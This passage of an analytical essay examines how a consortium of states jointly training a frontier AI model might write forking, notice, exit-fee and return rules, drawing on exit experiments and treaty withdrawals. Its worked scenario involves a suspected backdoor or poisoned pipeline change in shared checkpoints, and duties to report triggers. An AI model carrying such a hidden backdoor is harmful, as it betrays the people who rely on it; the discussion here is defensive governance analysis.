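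This estimate is probably too low for some members. A tax office doesn't need a frontier model, and B may not trust a free model, which could contain someone else's backdoor. A copy that B can inspect and keep training, and whose training records it holds, could be useful for years. Members with large clusters would find a fork valuable for much longer, so the same clause would give them a real alternative to membership but do much less for small members.

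Fast progress also strengthens the milder sanctions. A suspended member that stops receiving checkpoints falls further behind the frontier each day. Releasing the disputed checkpoint to B 40 days late would use up roughly a quarter to two thirds of its lead over free models.

### Experiments on walking away

*At-Will Relationships* (Wilson and Wu, 2016) used a laboratory game to test how people behave when they can leave a partnership. Pairs of students worked on a joint project, and each partner privately chose whether to make a costly effort. The project succeeded 98% of the time if both did, 50% if one did and 10% if neither did. Partners saw whether the project had succeeded but not what the other had chosen, so a failure didn't prove that the other had withheld effort. Each round had a 4/5 chance of leading to another. In some sessions, either partner could also end the partnership for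 good, and both then received a fixed payment per round.

Being free to leave made people more cooperative from the start. They cooperated in 62.6% of first rounds when they could leave, compared with 48.5% when they couldn't. The freedom to leave also made them more likely to keep cooperating after a failure.

The effect on the partnership depended on how much leaving paid. Two partners who both made the effort could expect $1.47 each per round, and two who both shirked could expect $1.15. When leaving paid less than a dollar, pairs were still together in 94–98% of rounds two to five. When it paid more than a dollar, this fell to 74–79%. Earnings dropped sharply as the payment passed a dollar, then recovered as it rose further, because breaking up cost less. This resembles Bednar's result, in that a moderately attractive exit did the most harm.

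#### Who gets the better deal

The rules for dividing the payment had a much larger effect. In one version, the partner who ended the relationship got $1.25 a round and the other got $0.75. By the last ten games, 88.9% of choices in the first round were to quit, as players tried to avoid being left with the smaller payment. When both partners quit, they averaged $1.00, less than the $1.15 they could have earned by staying and doing nothing.

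A badly written forking right could start the same race. If the first member to leave takes the newest checkpoint and hires the best staff, while the rest keep a smaller cluster and an older model, every member has a reason to leave before the others. The agreement should therefore offer every member the same checkpoint on the same terms, no matter when that member leaves.

In another version, a computerised judge with access to both partners' choices gave the $1.25 to whoever had cooperated more. First-round cooperation rose to 89.3%, the highest in the study. Most people kept cooperating even after a failure, presumably because anyone who had cooperated had little to fear from a breakup.

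The consortium model gives a similar result. Suppose outside reviewers decide whether an expelled member may take its fork, worth 12, and they rule correctly four times out of five, whether the member is honest or not. Membership is worth 14.9, and expulsion deters gains of up to 5.70. Both figures are higher than when expelled members leave without weights. The same reviewers would help more if they decided whether to expel the member at all, which gave 16.8 and 6.23 in the earlier calculation.

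Real reviewers, though, could judge only B's visible conduct, such as its logs and reruns. The judge's result also comes from only 27 people, and Wilson and Wu do not establish whether a human judge with incomplete information would perform as well.

#### When people use the option

In *Entry or Exit?*, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) studied a game that pairs played once. Each player had 20 tokens and could keep them or give them to a shared account. A kept token paid its owner 3 points, and a shared token paid both players 2 points each. Two players who gave everything would earn 80 points each, and two who gave nothing would earn 60. In one treatment, either player could cancel the deal after seeing the other's contribution, in which case both received 61 points.

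The threat of exit raised average contributions from 22% of the tokens to 47%. But at least one player cancelled in 76% of pairs, usually after giving more than the partner. These exits cancelled out the gain, leaving average earnings at 64.6 points with the exit option and 64.5 without it. Letting people choose before the game whether to play had no effect on contributions, which suggests that the power to leave matters more than having joined voluntarily.

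Those players could see who had given less. In Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017), *Better stuck together or free to go?*, players couldn't be sure, because their projects could also fail by bad luck. Either partner could switch to working alone and come back later. When working alone paid well, people left too often, partly because they overestimated the chance that their partner would leave and didn't want to be left alone. Being free to leave did not increase cooperation within the joint projects, and overall welfare was greater when leaving was hard. *Flexibility in Long-Term Relationships* likewise found that business partners earned more on average when they had to stay together than when they could separate and find new partners.

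These experiments are a better guide to fear and retaliation than to the value of a fork. They involved pairs of people playing for small sums, and no player left with a copy of anything dangerous. A consortium of four, unlike a pair, can also lose a member and continue. Still, the results fairly consistently show that being able to leave improves behaviour at first, but that attractive exits then break up partnerships both sides would have done better to keep, especially when the partners can't tell bad luck from bad faith.

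### What happens when states can leave treaties

Treaty makers face the same choice when they write withdrawal clauses. Barbara Koremenos, who studies treaty design, treats these clauses as a response to uncertainty, because governments are more willing to accept a binding agreement if they can reconsider it later. Laurence Helfer similarly argues that easy withdrawal may attract more members and deeper commitments, but he adds that it also makes it easy for each member to leave when a commitment becomes burdensome.

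Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a state to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The state must describe those events in its notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during its dispute with the inspectors. In June, after talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

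The notice period gave time for negotiation in 1993, but the duty to give reasons achieved very little, because North Korea judged for itself whether its reasons were sufficient. It also kept what it had built as a member. A consortium that asks a departing member to explain itself should expect the request to produce only an explanation.

Threats to leave are much more common than departures. Some unfulfilled threats are probably bluffs, but others may get a state enough of what it wants that it stays. In February 2016 the United Kingdom used its coming referendum to win concessions from the other EU members, including limits on welfare payments to EU migrants. Voters chose to leave that June anyway, and the concessions lapsed. The other governments had bargained with negotiators who didn't control the decision, and a consortium that tries to keep a member by making concessions to its government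 could make the same mistake.

### Accusing a partner in order to leave

C could use the dispute for strategic defection. Suppose C wants a model of its own and knows that B's pipeline change on day 50 was harmless. C raises the alarm on day 80, and nobody can clear B. The others return to the day 40 checkpoint to be safe. C then says it has lost confidence in the project and leaves with the day 80 checkpoint.

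Assume, for illustration, that each member owns a quarter of the machines and that training speeds up in proportion to their number. C has 20 days of the original run left to do, and the others have 60:

| | Days to finish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| C alone, from day 80 | 20 × 4 = 80 | $200 million |
| A, B and D, from day 40 | 60 × 4/3 = 80 | $600 million, or $200 million each |
| A, B and D, if they had kept day 80 | 20 × 4/3 ≈ 27 | $200 million, or $67 million each |
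| C alone, if it had to start from day 40 | 60 × 4 = 240 | $600 million |

The false accusation delays C's three former partners by 53 days and lets C finish on the same day as them, for the same price as each of them. A genuine coincidence and sensibly cautious partners are enough for this to work, so C doesn't need to forge evidence.

The others can't prove what C intended, so it is better to remove the advantage of the trick. Letting C take only the last checkpoint that all four signed before the accusation does that entirely in this example, because C then starts from day 40 and needs 240 days. The rule also suits a sincere accuser better than a false one, since someone who believes that B poisoned the run on day 50 has good reason to avoid the day 80 checkpoint.

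However, a demand for day 80 doesn't prove bad faith, because even a sincere member may be unwilling to pay for the whole rerun alone.

The members should also avoid rules under which a dispute improves a member's exit terms. The escrow that releases the weights once a quarantine has lasted more than 90 days has this flaw if it is the only way to get a copy. Anyone who wants a copy then needs a quarantine and has little reason to end it. A right to leave at any time on the same terms, with or without a dispute, removes that motive. C might still accuse B, because leaving over a suspected backdoor is easier to defend in public than leaving for profit.

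Members can use expulsion as a way to leave. Wilson and Wu tested a version in which the partner who ended the relationship received $1.25 and the other received $1.35. After a failure that followed their own effort, people ended the partnership 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% in similar games with equal payments. They shirked 49.2% of the time instead of 25.2%. If a consortium charges members for leaving but lets expelled members take the weights for free, a member that wants to leave will stay, stop cooperating and wait for the others to expel it.

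### Exit terms and who can enforce them

The members could attach several conditions to a fork. What matters is whether the others can still enforce them after the weights have gone.

| Condition | Purpose | Enforceable once the leaver has a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Fork only from the last jointly signed checkpoint | Makes a false accusation unprofitable | No. The others must keep newer checkpoints out of reach beforehand |
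| Notice period | Gives time to settle the quarrel and replace the leaver's work | No. It works only if the release comes at the end |
| Exit fee | Compensates the others and discourages leaving for small gains | Only from money deposited in advance |
| Continuing safety duties | Limits misuse and spread of the model | Partly. Inspectors can check declared copies but not hidden ones |
| Terms for return | Gives the leaver a reason to behave | Yes, as long as it wants to come back |

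#### Checkpoints and notice

The checkpoint rule and the notice period both depend on custody. If the members must act together to open the weights, they can release the day 40 file to C at the end of its notice and keep the rest locked. If every member receives each new base as it appears, as in Project Tapestry, C already has the weights it wants and doesn't need to give notice to get them.

A 90-day notice period would last nearly as long as the whole illustrative run, long enough for C to fall well behind. An innocent member that fears its partners might see that as the trap it was trying to avoid. Thirty days seems a reasonable compromise, since by then the outside reviewers will have heard B and the members will know whether B's logs match the reruns. C should keep paying and running its machines during those 30 days, because otherwise the notice period will protect nobody.

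#### An exit fee

Monetary unions have used exit fees. In the Latin Monetary Union, Belgium, France, Italy and Switzerland accepted one another's silver coins, and a member that left had to buy back all its silver held by the other members' banks. This was expensive because silver had lost much of its value against gold, which may partly explain why the union lasted until Switzerland withdrew in 1926. The fee was easy to calculate by counting the coins, but the harm that a fork does to a consortium's remaining members is a matter of opinion.

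In the model, a fee worth 6 quarters of membership reduces the value of a fork from 12 quarters to 6. The largest gain deterred rises from 1.75 to 3.07, but the value of membership falls from 16.1 to 13.2. Like a longer suspension, a fee protects the group by increasing what an innocent member loses through bad luck.

An exit penalty could distinguish between members if it varied with the circumstances. *Making exit costly but efficient* shows in a model of federations that such penalties can lead members to leave only when leaving is best for everybody. Even fixed penalties can help. A consortium might charge nothing if the majority has broken its own rules, a moderate amount if a member simply wants to leave, and the full deposit if the member has refused a rerun. The same scale should apply to expelled members, so that nobody has a reason to provoke an expulsion.

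Members need to pay their deposits before the run starts, because no court can reliably collect the money from a government afterwards. The deposits should sit in an account that neither a leaver nor its rivals can freeze. They also have to be large compared with what a fork is worth, which may be impossible to arrange for a rich state. If the model is worth billions to that state, losing $100 million won't deter it.

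#### Duties after leaving

Continuing safety duties are the hardest condition to enforce. A departing member could promise to guard the weights, keep the model's refusals and report any sign of a backdoor. The others could return its deposit in instalments as it passes inspections, giving it a reason to cooperate until the last payment. After that, the promise depends on goodwill. Instalments also fail if the member publishes the weights on its first day outside, because withholding the rest of the deposit cannot undo the damage.

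The duty to report backdoors is more likely to last than the other duties because both sides benefit. If C finds a trigger in the day 40 checkpoint, its former partners are exposed to it too, and they may find the next one.

#### Coming back

The remaining members always control whether a leaver can return. They might require it to pay its share of the cost of the training it missed, show signed records of what it did with its copy and accept extra review of its first run. These terms should be public from the start, because a member that doesn't know whether it can come back will delay leaving until the dispute is much worse, or will prepare never to return.

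The influence this gives the others depends on which branch improves faster. If C has frozen its copy, it falls further behind every month and has more reason to accept their terms. If C has kept pace on its own machines, it needs nothing from them and can start setting terms itself.
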